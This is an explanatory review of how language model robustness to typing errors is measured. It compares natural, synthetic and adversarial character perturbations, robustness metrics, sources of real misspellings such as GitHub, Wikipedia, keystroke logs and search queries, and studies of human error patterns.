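# Natural Typing Errors and Synthetic Character Perturbations in Tests of Language Model Robustness

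## Typing errors, artificial perturbations and what a robustness score measures

Typo robustness is the degree to which a language model keeps its performance when its input contains spelling and typing errors. The subject is older than chatbots, but it has mattered more in practice since large language models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT, began to take typed instructions. People hit the wrong key, drop letters and misspell words they never learned to spell. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* that most benchmarks assume clean input.

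Models that score the same on clean text can differ greatly in how much accuracy they lose to typos. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice knowledge questions. Both answered 69.2% correctly on clean text. With one typo inserted for every ten words, Qwen scored 68.6% and LLaMA 58.7%. A program generated the typos, so the gap may be different for errors made by real users.

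Researchers rely on programs to generate errors because misspellings are fairly rare in ordinary text, so collecting many real ones requires searching a lot of it. A program can corrupt any existing benchmark in seconds, at any error rate, and the correct answers stay valid. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Sperduti and Moreo (2025), found that artificial misspellings are the most common kind in the literature and that researchers rarely use real ones. But Zhao and colleagues complain that earlier methods often changed characters with little regard for how people type, and few studies check whether their artificial errors resemble real ones.

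### Natural, synthetic and adversarial errors

Natural noise consists of errors people made while writing or typing, taken from records of their text. A synthetic perturbation is a change that a program makes to clean text, such as swapping two random letters. An adversarial perturbation is a change found by searching for one that makes a particular model fail.

Suppose a user pastes a message from a shop into a chatbot and asks whether the refund will come before Friday. The sentences below are invented examples and do not come from an experiment.

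| Version | Sentence | Where the change came from |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The refund will definitely not arrive before Friday. | No change |
| Natural noise | The refund will definately not arrive before Friday. | A writer's own misspelling, copied from a record of real text |
| Synthetic perturbation | The refund will defiqnitely not arrive before Friday. | A program picked a word, a position and a letter at random |
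| Adversarial perturbation | The refund will definitely nt arrive before Friday. | A search tried many edits and kept one after which the model answered "yes" |

Each altered sentence differs from the clean one by a single character. A hurried typist could also produce the string "nt", but here it is adversarial because someone kept it after the model failed on it and threw away the edits that did no harm. An adversarial test can therefore show that a damaging typo exists, but its failure rate does not estimate how often users will encounter one. Sperduti and Moreo make the related point that any synthetic misspelling could plausibly occur naturally.

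Some methods fall between these categories. A researcher can collect real misspellings in an error table, which lists correct words with the misspellings people have produced for each, and then insert them into clean sentences. Belinkov and Bisk did this for early translation experiments in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017) and called the result natural noise. Sperduti and Moreo call it hybrid because the errors are real but a program places them. Their objection is fair, since an error table keeps the form of each error but not the circumstances in which someone made it.

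Searches for adversarial edits can also be white-box, with access to the model's internal parameters, or black-box, without it. TextBugger, a method that Sperduti and Moreo describe, looks for the words whose removal would change a classifier's output and misspells them. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, targeted important words but edited them at random. They used a model's gradients, which indicate how strongly each piece of the input affects the answer, to find the most important words, and then inserted a random letter or digit there, so that "a young swan" became "a youneg s5wan". Because the typos fall on important words, scores from such a test are likely to be worse than scores from the same number of typos scattered evenly over the text.

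Natural noise is also an imperfect standard, because errors collected from one population may not match those of the users a tester has in mind. Belinkov and Bisk took their Czech errors from essays by non-native speakers and their French ones from Wikipedia's edit history, and neither source consists of questions typed into a chatbot. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) adds that spelling mistakes may vary greatly between demographic groups and periods.

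### Edit operations and edit distance

Most character errors break down into four edit operations. Zhao and colleagues show each of them on a version of a famous nonsense sentence, "Colorless green ideas smell furiously", and connect each to a slip of the hand:

- Substitution replaces one character with another ("ideas" becomes "ideaa"), typically because the finger landed on a neighbouring key.
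- Insertion adds a character ("green" becomes "greenm"), for instance when a finger catches an extra key along with the right one.
- Deletion drops a character ("Colorless" becomes "Coorless").
- Transposition swaps two adjacent characters ("furiously" becomes "furioulsy"), often because the two hands got out of step.

The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of edit operations that turns one into the other. The distance between "tomorrow" and the misspelling "tommorow" is 2, since inserting a second "m" after the first and deleting one "r" turns the first into the second. Substituting "m" for the "o" in the fourth position and "o" for the "r" in the fifth gives the same result, so the error has two equally short descriptions. Anyone who counts how often people insert, delete or substitute letters needs a rule for choosing between such descriptions, and should report it.

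Software also differs in which edit operations it allows. The widely used Levenshtein distance, which *NAT* (2020) uses to align noisy text with its corrected version, allows insertions, deletions and substitutions but not transpositions. "Teh" is therefore two edits from "the", but only one if transpositions are allowed. If a tester admits only errors at distance 1, the choice of library determines whether the test includes one of the most common typing errors.

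Edit distance is a poor guide to how human an error looks. The testing toolkit *TextFlint* (2021) has one function that inserts typical misspellings, such as "difinately" for "definitely", and another that edits a random letter, such as "Irland" for "Ireland". The typical misspelling is two edits from the correct word, while the random error is only one edit away.

### What a typo does to the model's input

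A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are common words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and a language model works on the resulting sequence rather than on letters. One wrong letter can change that sequence. In an example from Tsuji and colleagues, "young" is a single token, but "youneg" becomes two, "you" and "neg", neither of which is related to youth. The model has to recover the intended word from the fragments and the surrounding text. This may be easier for frequent human misspellings than for random strings, because the text from which models learn contains those misspellings. "Definately" probably appears in that text many times where "definitely" would stand, so a model can learn its fragments as another spelling of the word, whereas "defiqnitely" hardly ever appears. Zhao and colleagues give this as a possible reason for their finding that models generally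 did better on typos from their keyboard-aware generator, MulTypo, than on random edits.

Models constantly have to recover words from pieces, since tokenizers also split many correctly spelled words. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, counted 22 distinct tokens that GPT-4 uses for "strawberry" with different capitals, spaces and punctuation marks, even without misspellings. Models don't fully recover from typing errors, though. Tsuji and colleagues gave Gemma 2 models dictionary definitions and asked for the word, using only items that each model had answered correctly on clean text. Inserting one character into the most important token cut accuracy from 100% to 86% in the 2-billion-parameter model and to 95% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Falling Short*, also found that larger models were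 more robust.

### Absolute drop, relative drop and share retained

Write C for a model's score on clean text and N for its score on the same items with errors. Three figures are in common use:

- absolute drop = C − N
- relative drop = (C − N) / C
- share of the clean score retained = N / C

Relative drop and share retained always add up to 1, so they rank models identically. Names vary between papers: "performance drop rate" is the relative drop, and "relative robustness", a term from research on vision models, is the share retained. Sperduti and Moreo report that most studies simply compare the clean and noisy scores. The choice matters as soon as two models start from different clean scores, as these invented ones do:

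| | Clean score | Score with typos | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 10 points | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| Model B | 50 | 42 | 8 points | 16.0% | 84.0% |

B is more robust by absolute drop, while A is more robust by relative drop or share retained, and both figures are correct. With typos, A gives ten fewer correct answers per 100 questions and B gives eight fewer, but B had fewer correct answers to begin with and lost a larger share of them.

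The same effect appears in published results. Zhao and colleagues report a relative drop of 5.7% for both the smallest and the largest Qwen model at a typo rate of 10%. Their scores imply that the small model lost about 1.7 points and the large one about 2.9. Liu and colleagues give a more detailed example with IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether a model follows explicit instructions. The drops and shares below are calculated from their scores on clean text and at a typo rate of 70%, or seven typos for every ten words.

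| | Clean score | Score with typos | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 78.4 | 52.9 | 25.5 points | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.7 | 55.5 | 19.2 points | 25.7% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 43.4 | 13.3 points | 23.5% | 76.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 56.0 | 37.7 | 18.3 points | 32.7% | 67.3% |

ChatGPT-5.2 has by far the largest absolute drop, but its relative drop is about the same as LLaMA's. Qwen2.5-7B has the smallest loss on every measure, yet it scores almost ten points below ChatGPT-5.2 on the corrupted text. A buyer who used the last three columns to choose the "most robust" model would get worse answers than from ChatGPT-5.2, with or without typos. Robustness reports should therefore always include C and N themselves.

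Low scores distort all three figures. On a four-option multiple-choice test, guessing earns about 25%. A model that scores 30% on clean text and 25% on perturbed text is doing no better than guessing on the perturbed text, but its absolute drop is only 5 points and it retains 83% of its score.

Averaging relative drops across items can also mislead. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) calculates the relative drop for single items. An item that falls from 0.8 to 0.1 has a drop of 87.5%, while one that rises from 0.1 to 0.8 has a drop of −700%. The average is about −306%, which looks like a large improvement, although the mean score is 0.45 both before and after. The ratio is undefined for an item that scores zero on clean text and more than zero with typos. Averaging the scores before dividing avoids both problems, at least where the overall clean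 score is well above zero.

A drop in accuracy measures only the net change. If typos in a 100-item test turn six right answers wrong and four wrong answers right, accuracy falls by 2 percentage points, although ten answers have changed. Some researchers therefore also report consistency, the share of items for which the model gives the same output on the clean and misspelled versions.

### How much users lose, and which model loses least

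People run typo tests to measure how much performance real users lose to typing errors, or to find which model loses least. The size of the loss matters to someone deciding whether to add a spelling corrector, and the ranking matters to someone choosing a model. A test can rank the models correctly but misestimate the loss, or the reverse.

Suppose, with invented figures again, that real users' errors lower the scores of three models by 2, 4 and 6 points. A test with random edits at a high rate might lower them by 7, 11 and 15 points. Rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the models, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. Here it is 1, but the test's average loss of 11 points is nearly three times the true average of 4. Another test might lower the scores by 5, 4 and 3 points. Its average loss is exactly right, but it reverses the order of the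 models, so the rank correlation is −1.

A test most easily misestimates the size of the loss by using an unrealistic error rate. On MMLU, Liu and colleagues measured a loss of 0.8 points for ChatGPT-5.2 at a typo rate of 10% and 4.9 points at 70%. Each figure applies to users only if they make typos at that rate, and Sperduti and Moreo point out that test builders deliberately make misspellings more frequent than they are in real text. If random strings are harder to recover than familiar misspellings, a test built from random strings also overstates the loss, even at the correct rate.

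Synthetic errors that exaggerate the harm of typos leave the ranking of models unchanged if they affect all models equally. The ranking can change if, for instance, one model has learned many common misspellings while another handles common and uncommon ones alike. The error rate can also change the ranking. On IFEval, ChatGPT-5.2 leads DeepSeek-V3.2 by 3.7 points on clean text but trails it by 2.6 points at a typo rate of 70%. The ranking reverses somewhere between those rates, so which model serves a group of users better depends on whether their typo rate is above or below that point.

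## Collecting real errors from edit histories, keystroke logs and query logs

To build a test from natural noise, a researcher needs to pair what somebody typed with what they meant to type. Ordinary text contains only what they typed, so the intended word has to come from a correction by the typist or someone else, such as a later editor, or from a text the typist was copying. The source of the intended word largely determines which errors the collection can contain.

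### Fixes that programmers labelled "typo"

Hagiwara and Mita (2019), in *GitHub Typo Corpus*, collected their errors from GitHub, a website where programmers store the code and documentation of their projects along with every earlier version. Programmers save changes in batches called commits and describe each commit in a short message. Many of these messages contain the word "typo", so the programmers have already labelled the corrections. In many projects a colleague also reviews each change before it goes in, which keeps out most of the vandalism that Wikipedia suffers from. The collection took five steps:

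1. Hagiwara and Mita selected projects with at least 50 stars (a sign that other users value them), a size between 1 MB and 1 GB, a licence that permits reuse, and some record of proposed or reviewed changes between November 2017 and September 2019. This gave 43,462 projects.
2. They went through every commit in the main version of each project and kept those whose message contained "typo".
3. Within each commit they paired every deleted line with the line inserted directly after it and called the pair an edit. They dropped commits with more than ten edits, which probably did more than fix typos. At this point they had 335,488 commits and 685,377 edits.
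4. Much of the text on GitHub is program code, so they ran a language detector on both lines and discarded the pair if either line was code or if the two were in different languages. Slightly more than half of the edits survived: 353,055, from 203,270 commits.
5. Fluent speakers labelled 200 edits each in English, Simplified Chinese and Japanese as mechanical (punctuation and capitals), spelling, grammatical or semantic, meaning that the edit changed what the text meant. About a third were semantic. Hagiwara and Mita then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on the remaining edits in the three languages.

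The classifier uses three features: how much more fluent a small language model rates the new line than the old one, the edit distance between the lines divided by the length of the longer one, and whether the edit changed only numbers. In cross-validation on the labelled English edits, 87.4% of the edits it marked as typos were typos, and it found 96.9% of all the typos. It marked 255,056 of the 339,430 English edits as typos. If the precision measured on 200 examples holds for all of these, about 32,000 of them are changes of meaning. Hagiwara and Mita also published the doubtful edits, each with the classifier's score, so a tester can set a higher minimum score and use a smaller collection.

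"Typo" here also covers more than misspelled words. After semantic edits were removed, the English sample contained 142 corrections, of which only 56 (39%) were spelling errors. The others included missing commas, wrong capitals and grammatical errors such as "it's" for "its". A tester who wants only misspellings has to filter again, though if that share holds across the corpus, roughly 100,000 would remain in English. English accounts for 96% of the edits, partly because the search word was English. French has only 1,130 and German 700, and Hagiwara and Mita trained no classifier for either.

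These are residual errors, still in the text when the author saved it, and they come from documentation and code comments ("any thread trys to lock"). The data don't include corrections that the programmer described as "fix spelling" or made in a large proofreading pass, or errors that nobody noticed.

### Wikipedia's revision history

Wikipedia also keeps every version of every article, covers many more subjects and languages, and has been the more popular source. But it has no dependable label for typo fixes. *Corpora Generation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2019), which pairs consecutive versions of articles, reports that the vast majority of edits are not grammatical corrections. Popular articles also have so many revisions that their topics would dominate the data, so the paper takes only log₁.₅(n) pairs from an article with n revisions, or about 17 pairs from an article with 1,000.

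The quality of a Wikipedia collection depends on its filters. Max and Wisniewski (2010), in *Mining Naturally-occurring Corrections and Paraphrases from Wikipedia's Revision History*, built the French corpus WiCoPaCo, from which Belinkov and Bisk later took their French errors. Max and Wisniewski compared versions of each article and kept passages in which a human editor had replaced up to seven words with others. They excluded edits by bots, edits that only added or removed words, changes to punctuation or capitals alone, and rewrites that shared too few words with the original. This left 408,816 replacements, each with its surrounding paragraph. When they inspected the replacements, they found spelling fixes mixed with paraphrases, factual corrections and vandalism, such as "peace" changed to "l'apéro" (pre-dinner drinks).

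To get a corpus of spelling errors, Max and Wisniewski took the replacements of single words and looked up both words in a spell checker's dictionary. If only the new word was in the dictionary, the old one was a non-word error. If both were, the editor had either fixed a real-word error or chosen a different word. To separate these two cases, they kept only pairs with an edit distance of at most three. For non-word errors, they allowed a distance of up to five. They collected 72,493 non-word errors and 74,100 real-word errors.

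The real-word errors are less reliable. An editor who corrects "père" (father) to "frère" (brother) in a biography replaces one dictionary word with another that is two edits away, so the change passes as a spelling correction. Max and Wisniewski suggest that users of the data keep a pair of words A and B only if editors change A to B significantly more often than B to A.

Zesch (2012), in *Measuring Contextual Fitness Using Error Contexts Extracted from the Wikipedia Revision History*, collected only real-word errors, in English and German, and filtered much more strictly. He looked for pairs of sentences in neighbouring revisions that differed in exactly one word. He rejected a pair if the old word was rare on the web, part of a name, a common function word or a form of the same word as its replacement ("car" and "cars"). He also rejected pairs in which the two words had closely related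 meanings, such as "house" and "hut", and any error that an ordinary spell checker could detect. He removed some of the remaining pairs by hand, including one in which an editor had wrongly changed a beetle's "weight" to "wait". From 5 million revisions he obtained 466 English and 200 German errors. He estimated that the full English history, with 305 million revisions, would yield more than 10,000.

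The German set is thus clean but tiny, and by design it contains no ordinary misspellings. Belinkov and Bisk combined it with MERLIN, a corpus of texts by language learners, to build the German noise for their early translation experiments. Their German error table therefore mixes encyclopedia editors' word confusions with learners' mistakes.

At the other extreme, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, used very light filters to cover six languages. They inspected 320,000 Wikipedia pages and paired words that editors had removed with words that editors had added if the two were one edit apart, contained no special characters, and had at least two letters each. Their dictionary, WikiTypo, has 15,000 entries for German, 14,900 for French, 9,370 for English, 8,200 for Spanish, 4,060 for Turkish and 3,300 for Hindi.

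None of the three conditions separates a typo from a change of meaning. When a band loses its drummer, an editor may change "has" to "had". The two words are one edit apart, so "has" can enter the error dictionary as a misspelling of "had". "Colour" can likewise enter as a misspelling of "color". Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues don't mention checking the pairs against a dictionary or by hand, so the share of such entries is unknown. Even a small share could matter, because they inserted the errors into XNLI, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. If an inserted word changes what a sentence means, the official answer may no longer be right, and a model that reads the new sentence correctly would be marked wrong.

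The one-edit rule also kept transpositions, swaps of two different neighbouring letters, out of the dictionary. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues used Levenshtein distance, which counts a transposition as two edits. A test built from WikiTypo uses errors that people made in public text, but it leaves out one of the four basic edit operations.

All three Wikipedia collections also contain few misspelled names. Max and Wisniewski discarded edits whose corrected word was missing from the dictionary, as most names are, and Zesch deliberately filtered names out. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues found so few in WikiTypo that they used a keyboard-based program to generate typos for their name-recognition benchmark, so their results on it come from synthetic perturbations, despite the paper's title. Chatbot users often ask about people, towns, medicines and products, and they may well misspell those names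 more often than ordinary words such as "definitely".

Edit histories also don't show how common errors are, because they leave out the many sentences that nobody needed to change. For this reason, *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains* (2020) argues that choosing a benchmark's sentences through Wikipedia edits introduces a "substantial bias", so scores on that benchmark do not represent performance on full-length articles.

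### What people fix before anyone else sees it

Keystroke logs contain errors that edit histories miss because the typist removed them before submitting the text. Baba and Suzuki (2012), in *How Are Spelling Errors Generated and Corrected?*, recorded the keystrokes of paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers composed their own sentences, either describing a photograph or writing what a pictured person or animal might be saying. They did not know that their typing was being studied. The text box ignored the mouse and arrow keys, so workers could correct errors only with backspace.

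Baba and Suzuki reconstruct each misspelling from the worker's keystrokes. Suppose a worker types "misssp", presses backspace twice, and types "pell", which leaves "misspell". They compare "misssp" with each beginning of the final word ("miss", "missp", "misspe" and so on) and find that "missp" is the closest, at one edit. They conclude that the worker typed "misssp" for "missp", add the remaining letters "ell" to "misssp", and record the pair "missspell" and "misspell". They kept pairs at most two edits apart, 44,104 in English and 4,808 in Japanese, and released the data for research.

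The person who made the error also corrected it, so nobody had to guess the intended word. However, the worker never typed the full string "missspell", which was extrapolated from an interrupted word. People also press backspace when they change their minds, so replacing "cat" with "cats" leaves the same kind of trace as fixing a typo.

Baba and Suzuki compared these errors with 10,608 misspellings from published lists, including Wikipedia's list of common misspellings, which they used to represent errors that writers overlook. Substitutions were the most common type in the logs, and deletions were the most common on the lists. They infer that writers notice a wrong letter more easily than a missing one. But the lists come from different writers and count each misspelling once, however often people make it, so part of the difference may have other causes.

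Still, the mechanism they propose would change what each source contains. Here is how it would work with invented numbers, for typists who make equally many substitutions and deletions:

| | Substitutions | Deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 100 |
| Fixed while typing (80% and 50%) | 80 | 50 |
| Left in the submitted text | 20 | 50 |
| Later fixed by an editor (60% and 30%) | 12 | 15 |

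The same people appear to make mostly substitutions in a log of corrections, mostly deletions in their submitted text, and nearly equal numbers of both in an edit history. A language model receives the submitted text, so a test should imitate the third row. Baba and Suzuki's logs correspond to the second row, and GitHub and Wikipedia to the fourth.

### Typing what the screen shows

The largest keystroke collections come from people who copied sentences. Researchers at Aalto University in Finland and their collaborators ran two such studies on the web. Dhakal and colleagues published the first in 2018, with about 168,000 volunteers who mostly used desktop and laptop keyboards. Palin and colleagues published the second, on phones and tablets, in 2019. Both teams released their keystroke data. According to *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the 37,000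 volunteers in the mobile study each transcribed 15 sentences and reported their age, gender, language proficiency, typing habits and type of keyboard.

When people copy a text, the intended wording is known, and any text can be used. A tester could have people retype a benchmark's questions to collect real errors in questions with known answers. Those answers may no longer be correct if an error changes a number or a name.

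In copying tasks, the correct spelling is on the screen, so a person who believes that the word is "definately" may notice the mistake. Errors from not knowing a spelling therefore probably become rarer, while slips of the finger remain. Copyists also have to type every word they are given, whereas people composing a message may avoid words that are hard to spell. Baba and Suzuki's picture tasks avoid these problems, but they provide no target text against which to check the result.

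Shi and colleagues combined the mobile data with three smaller studies in a benchmark called TypingError. It scores simulated typists, not language models, on how well they imitate people. It is useful here because it divides typing data into three levels according to which errors the typist could fix.

| Level | Corrections allowed | Whose typing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 8 young adults (average age 23.6), 8 people with Parkinson's disease, 15 people aged 67 to 89 |
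| 1 | By hand, with backspace | 30 Finnish speakers in a laboratory, and 5,140 typing records from the mobile study |
| 2 | By hand and by autocorrection | 148 typing records from the mobile study |

All of these people copied phrases or sentences on a touchscreen. Level 0 captures every error people make, including those they would normally fix, so a test that used these errors at their original rate would overstate how many errors a language model receives. The final text at levels 1 and 2 contains only the errors that remained after correction.

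How many errors remain depends heavily on the instructions. The Finnish participants were told to submit sentences without errors. They fixed errors amounting to 9.38% of their keystrokes and left 0.56%, so about 6% of their errors remained. In the level 1 records from the mobile study, volunteers fixed 4.95% and left 3.44%, so about 41% remained. Shi and colleagues remark that the online volunteers were faster and more careless. People typing questions to a chatbot are not told to be careful, so they may behave more like the volunteers. However, neither group was typing to get something it needed, as a person asking a chatbot a question may be.

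Level 2, the closest to how most people type on phones, has the least data. Its 148 records all come from people using Google's phone keyboard with autocorrection but without word suggestions or swiping. In these records, 3.39% of keystrokes were errors that stayed in the text, almost the same as at level 1. Different people produced the two sets of records, so the comparison does not show that autocorrection is useless.

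### Search queries, posts and games

People who misspell a search often get poor results and type the query again. Anyone with access to a search engine's logs can pair the two attempts. A typical set of rules pairs two queries if they came from the same internet address within five minutes, a word in the second is one to three edits from a word in the first, and the second word is at least ten times as common in the documents the engine searches. Applied to about two months of logs from a medical literature search engine, such rules yielded roughly a million edits.

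The order of the queries helps test whether these pairs are corrections. If people just happened to search for similar words, the common word would come before the unknown one about as often as after it. In the medical logs, the common word came after the unknown one far more often.

Query pairs come from people who wanted an answer and were not in an experiment, and in that respect they are the closest of these sources to chatbot prompts. However, the selection rules strongly affect which errors appear. Requiring the second word to be much more common removes confusions between two frequent words, such as "form" and "from". Errors are also missing when searchers did not retype the query because they gave up, found the right page anyway, or used an engine that silently corrected it. Most queries are only two or three words long, so they show how people misspell terms but little about how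 they mistype sentences.

Annotators can find the misspelled queries that nobody retyped by reading a random sample of a log and writing a correction wherever one seems necessary. Because the sample also includes correct queries, researchers can use it to estimate how often errors occur. However, the annotators have to guess the intended word. Baba and Suzuki make the same point about errors that remain in ordinary text, and a two-word query provides very little context. The intended word is easier to guess in longer texts. One collection listed in *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains* has annotations for 100 essays by native English-speaking students, although people write essays much more carefully than prompts.

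Public posts are another source of residual errors. Baba and Suzuki describe earlier work that searched Twitter for words that were in no dictionary, close in spelling to a dictionary word and much rarer than it. *Analysis of English Spelling Errors in a Word-Typing Game* (2016) points out that it is unclear which word the typist intended in such cases, and collects errors from a typing game instead. As in the copying studies, the intended word is known because players are told what to type. But they type words outside of sentences, so the game misses errors that depend on what a typist was about to write next.

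### Which source supports which claim

| Source | Claims it can support | Claims it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Typo Corpus (Hagiwara and Mita) | How a model copes with errors that programmers overlooked at first and later fixed, mainly in English | How often such errors occur; how a model copes with casual messages |
| WiCoPaCo (Max and Wisniewski) | How a model copes with French misspellings that Wikipedia editors fixed | Effects of misspelled names; effects of real-word errors, unless someone first checks the pairs |
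| Wikipedia real-word errors (Zesch) | Whether a model copes with a wrong but valid word, on a few hundred cases | Anything about ordinary misspellings |
| WikiTypo (Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues) | Rough comparisons across six languages for changes of one letter | Effects of transpositions or misspelled names; precise losses, unless someone first removes changes of meaning |
| Keystroke pairs (Baba and Suzuki) | Which errors people make and fix while composing | Which errors reach a model |
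| Aalto desktop and mobile studies | How error rates vary with typist and keyboard when people copy text | How often people misspell words they choose themselves |
| TypingError level 0 (Shi and colleagues) | Which errors small groups make on a touchscreen without corrections | What submitted text looks like |
| TypingError levels 1 and 2 | How much error remains after correction, under given instructions | How much remains in real prompts; at level 2, anything that needs a large sample |
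| Pairs of search queries | How searchers misspell terms and then fix them | How many queries contain errors; how people mistype sentences |
| Annotated random samples of queries | How many queries contain errors | With certainty, what the searcher meant |

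## Measuring what human spelling and typing errors look like

Researchers have counted human spelling errors since the 1960s, mostly to build better spelling correctors. A tester can compare synthetic typos with these counts, but each count describes particular people using a particular device. Kukich (1992) collected many of the early figures in the survey *Automatically Correcting Words in Text* and warned against generalising from one kind of text to another.

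### The share of errors that are a single edit

Damerau (1964), in *A technique for computer detection and correction of spelling errors*, described a corrector that assumes each misspelled word is a single edit from the intended one. According to Kukich, about 80% of the misspelled words Damerau studied met this condition. She also reports counts by Pollock and Zamora for scientific text and by Mitton for school essays. Flor, Futagi and colleagues (2015), in *Patterns of misspellings in L2 and L1 English*, counted errors in 3,000 timed essays from the GRE and TOEFL admission exams, which candidates typed on QWERTY keyboards without a spell checker.

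| Text | Misspellings counted | Share one edit from the intended word |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific and scholarly text in seven chemistry databases (Pollock and Zamora) | Over 50,000, non-words only | 94% |
| Exam essays by native speakers of English (Flor and colleagues) | 2,878, non-words only | 83% |
| Exam essays by non-native speakers (Flor and colleagues) | 18,264, non-words only | 79% |
| Handwritten essays by high-school students (Mitton) | 4,128, including real-word errors | 69% |

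Scholarly authors usually know how to spell the words they use, so most errors left in their text are probably typing slips, which tend to be small. Mitton's students used pens, so none of their errors came from hitting the wrong key. The gap between native and non-native exam candidates mostly reflects writing skill. Among GRE essays with the same score, native and non-native writers made equally severe errors, measured by edit distance, and severity fell as scores rose. Flor and colleagues chose similar numbers of essays at every score, so very weak and very strong writers are more common in their sample than among exam candidates overall.

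In the exam essays, 14% of non-word errors were two edits from the intended word and 6% were three or more. "Naiberhouad", for example, is six edits from "neighborhood". A generator that makes one edit per word cannot produce these errors. Kukich notes that heavily distorted, sound-based misspellings are harder to correct.

The evidence for search queries is weaker. *On Searching Misspelled Collections* (Soo and Frieder, 2014) reports that the four edit operations cause over two thirds of misspelled queries. However, one of the two works it cites for this figure is Pollock and Zamora's study of scientific text, and the figure does not show how many queries contain only one edit.

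### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Typing errors have three kinds of cause. In a slip, the typist knows which key to press but the finger does something else. In a lapse, the typist forgets to press a key. In a mistake, the typist presses the intended keys but is wrong about the spelling. Shi and colleagues use the same three terms for their simulated typist, Typoist, but by "mistake" they mean misreading the screen or the position of a finger, because Typoist copies text that is already spelled correctly. Kukich's term "cognitive error" is closer to the meaning of "mistake" used here.

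| Cause | What goes wrong | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The finger lands on a neighbouring key, misses every key, taps twice, catches two keys or strikes too early | Substitution, deletion, insertion and transposition |
| Lapse | The typist skips a keystroke | Deletion |
| Mistake | The typist believes in a wrong spelling | Swapped vowels ("visable"), a missing double letter ("tomorow"), a dropped silent letter ("tecniques"), spelling by sound ("nacherly" for "naturally") |

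Only slips depend on keyboard layout, because they are the only errors in which the finger misses the intended key. Someone who misspells "visible" as "visable" hits the intended key, so the wrong letter can be far from the right one, as "a" is from "i". A forgotten letter can also be anywhere on the keyboard.

Even typing slips only partly follow the keyboard layout. In Grudin's 1983 study, as described by Kukich, six expert and eight novice typists copied magazine articles, and in 58% of their substitutions the wrong key was next to the right one. Typists were also more likely to replace a rare letter with a common neighbour than the reverse, even after Grudin allowed for how often each letter occurs. It is unclear how many errors the 58% is based on, because Kukich reports 3,800 substitutions in about 60,000 characters, which is inconsistent with the average error rates of 1% and 3.2%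 that she also gives. Some of the other 42% may come from typing ahead. Baba and Suzuki found that people often replace a letter with one due later in the word, as in "puclic" for "public", where the "c" key is not next to "b".

Spelling mistakes produce different letter substitutions from typing slips. In a study also described in Kukich's survey, Kernighan and colleagues collected 25,000 misspellings from news agency text and found "a" typed for "e" 238 times. The two keys are not neighbours, but the letters often sound alike in unstressed syllables. They kept only misspellings with exactly one possible correction, which probably removed many errors in short words, since a short misspelling usually resembles several words.

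The share of errors that come from sound depends on the task. In the handwritten essays Mitton studied, 44% of the errors involved words or spellings that sound alike. When ten Dutch speakers wrote down 123 surnames from a recording, 38% of their spellings were wrong but phonetically plausible.

Nobody can reliably sort a whole collection of errors by cause. "Recieve" may come from a false belief about the spelling or from hitting two keys in the wrong order, and the string is the same either way. For this reason, Flor and colleagues did not guess at causes and measured only edit distance, word length and word frequency.

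### Keyboards, touchscreens and different typists

The mix of edit operations varies with the device and the typist. In the table below, the desktop figures come from 783 of the volunteers in the large desktop copying study, and the touchscreen figures from the benchmark by Shi and colleagues. All are percentages of keystrokes or characters.

| Typists | Substitution | Deletion | Insertion | Transposition |
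|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop volunteers, including errors they fixed | 1.65 | 0.80 | 0.67 | Not counted separately |
| 8 young adults, touchscreen, no corrections allowed | 3.47 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 15 people aged 67 to 89, touchscreen, no corrections allowed | 5.80 | 10.80 | 4.60 | 0.00 |
| 8 people with Parkinson's disease, touchscreen, no corrections allowed | 12.38 | 1.13 | 6.63 | 0.69 |
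| Phone volunteers (5,140 records), backspace allowed | 1.78 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Phone volunteers (148 records), autocorrection on | 1.58 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 0.08 |

The young adults on touchscreens made about twice as many substitutions as the desktop volunteers, and substitutions made up 88% of their errors. Small keys are easy to miss. The group made fewer deletions and insertions, but it had only eight people, so those rates are rough. In the two large web studies, volunteers also left more errors uncorrected on phones (about 2.3% of characters) than on desktop keyboards (1.2%), perhaps because fixing an error takes more effort on a phone.

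Most errors by Grudin's six expert typists were insertions, made by hitting two adjacent keys at once, while the novices mostly made substitutions. Among the desktop volunteers, even the fastest typists made more substitutions than any other error, so Grudin's result may not hold for fast typists in general.

The older participants left out letters about 60 times as often as the young adults. Shi and colleagues attribute this to forgetfulness, which would make the omissions lapses. Inexperience may also have contributed. The researchers who collected the data first gave the older participants practice tasks to get them used to touchscreens, and this group typed fewer than five words a minute, compared with 29 for the young adults. Taps too light for the screen to register would also look like forgotten letters.

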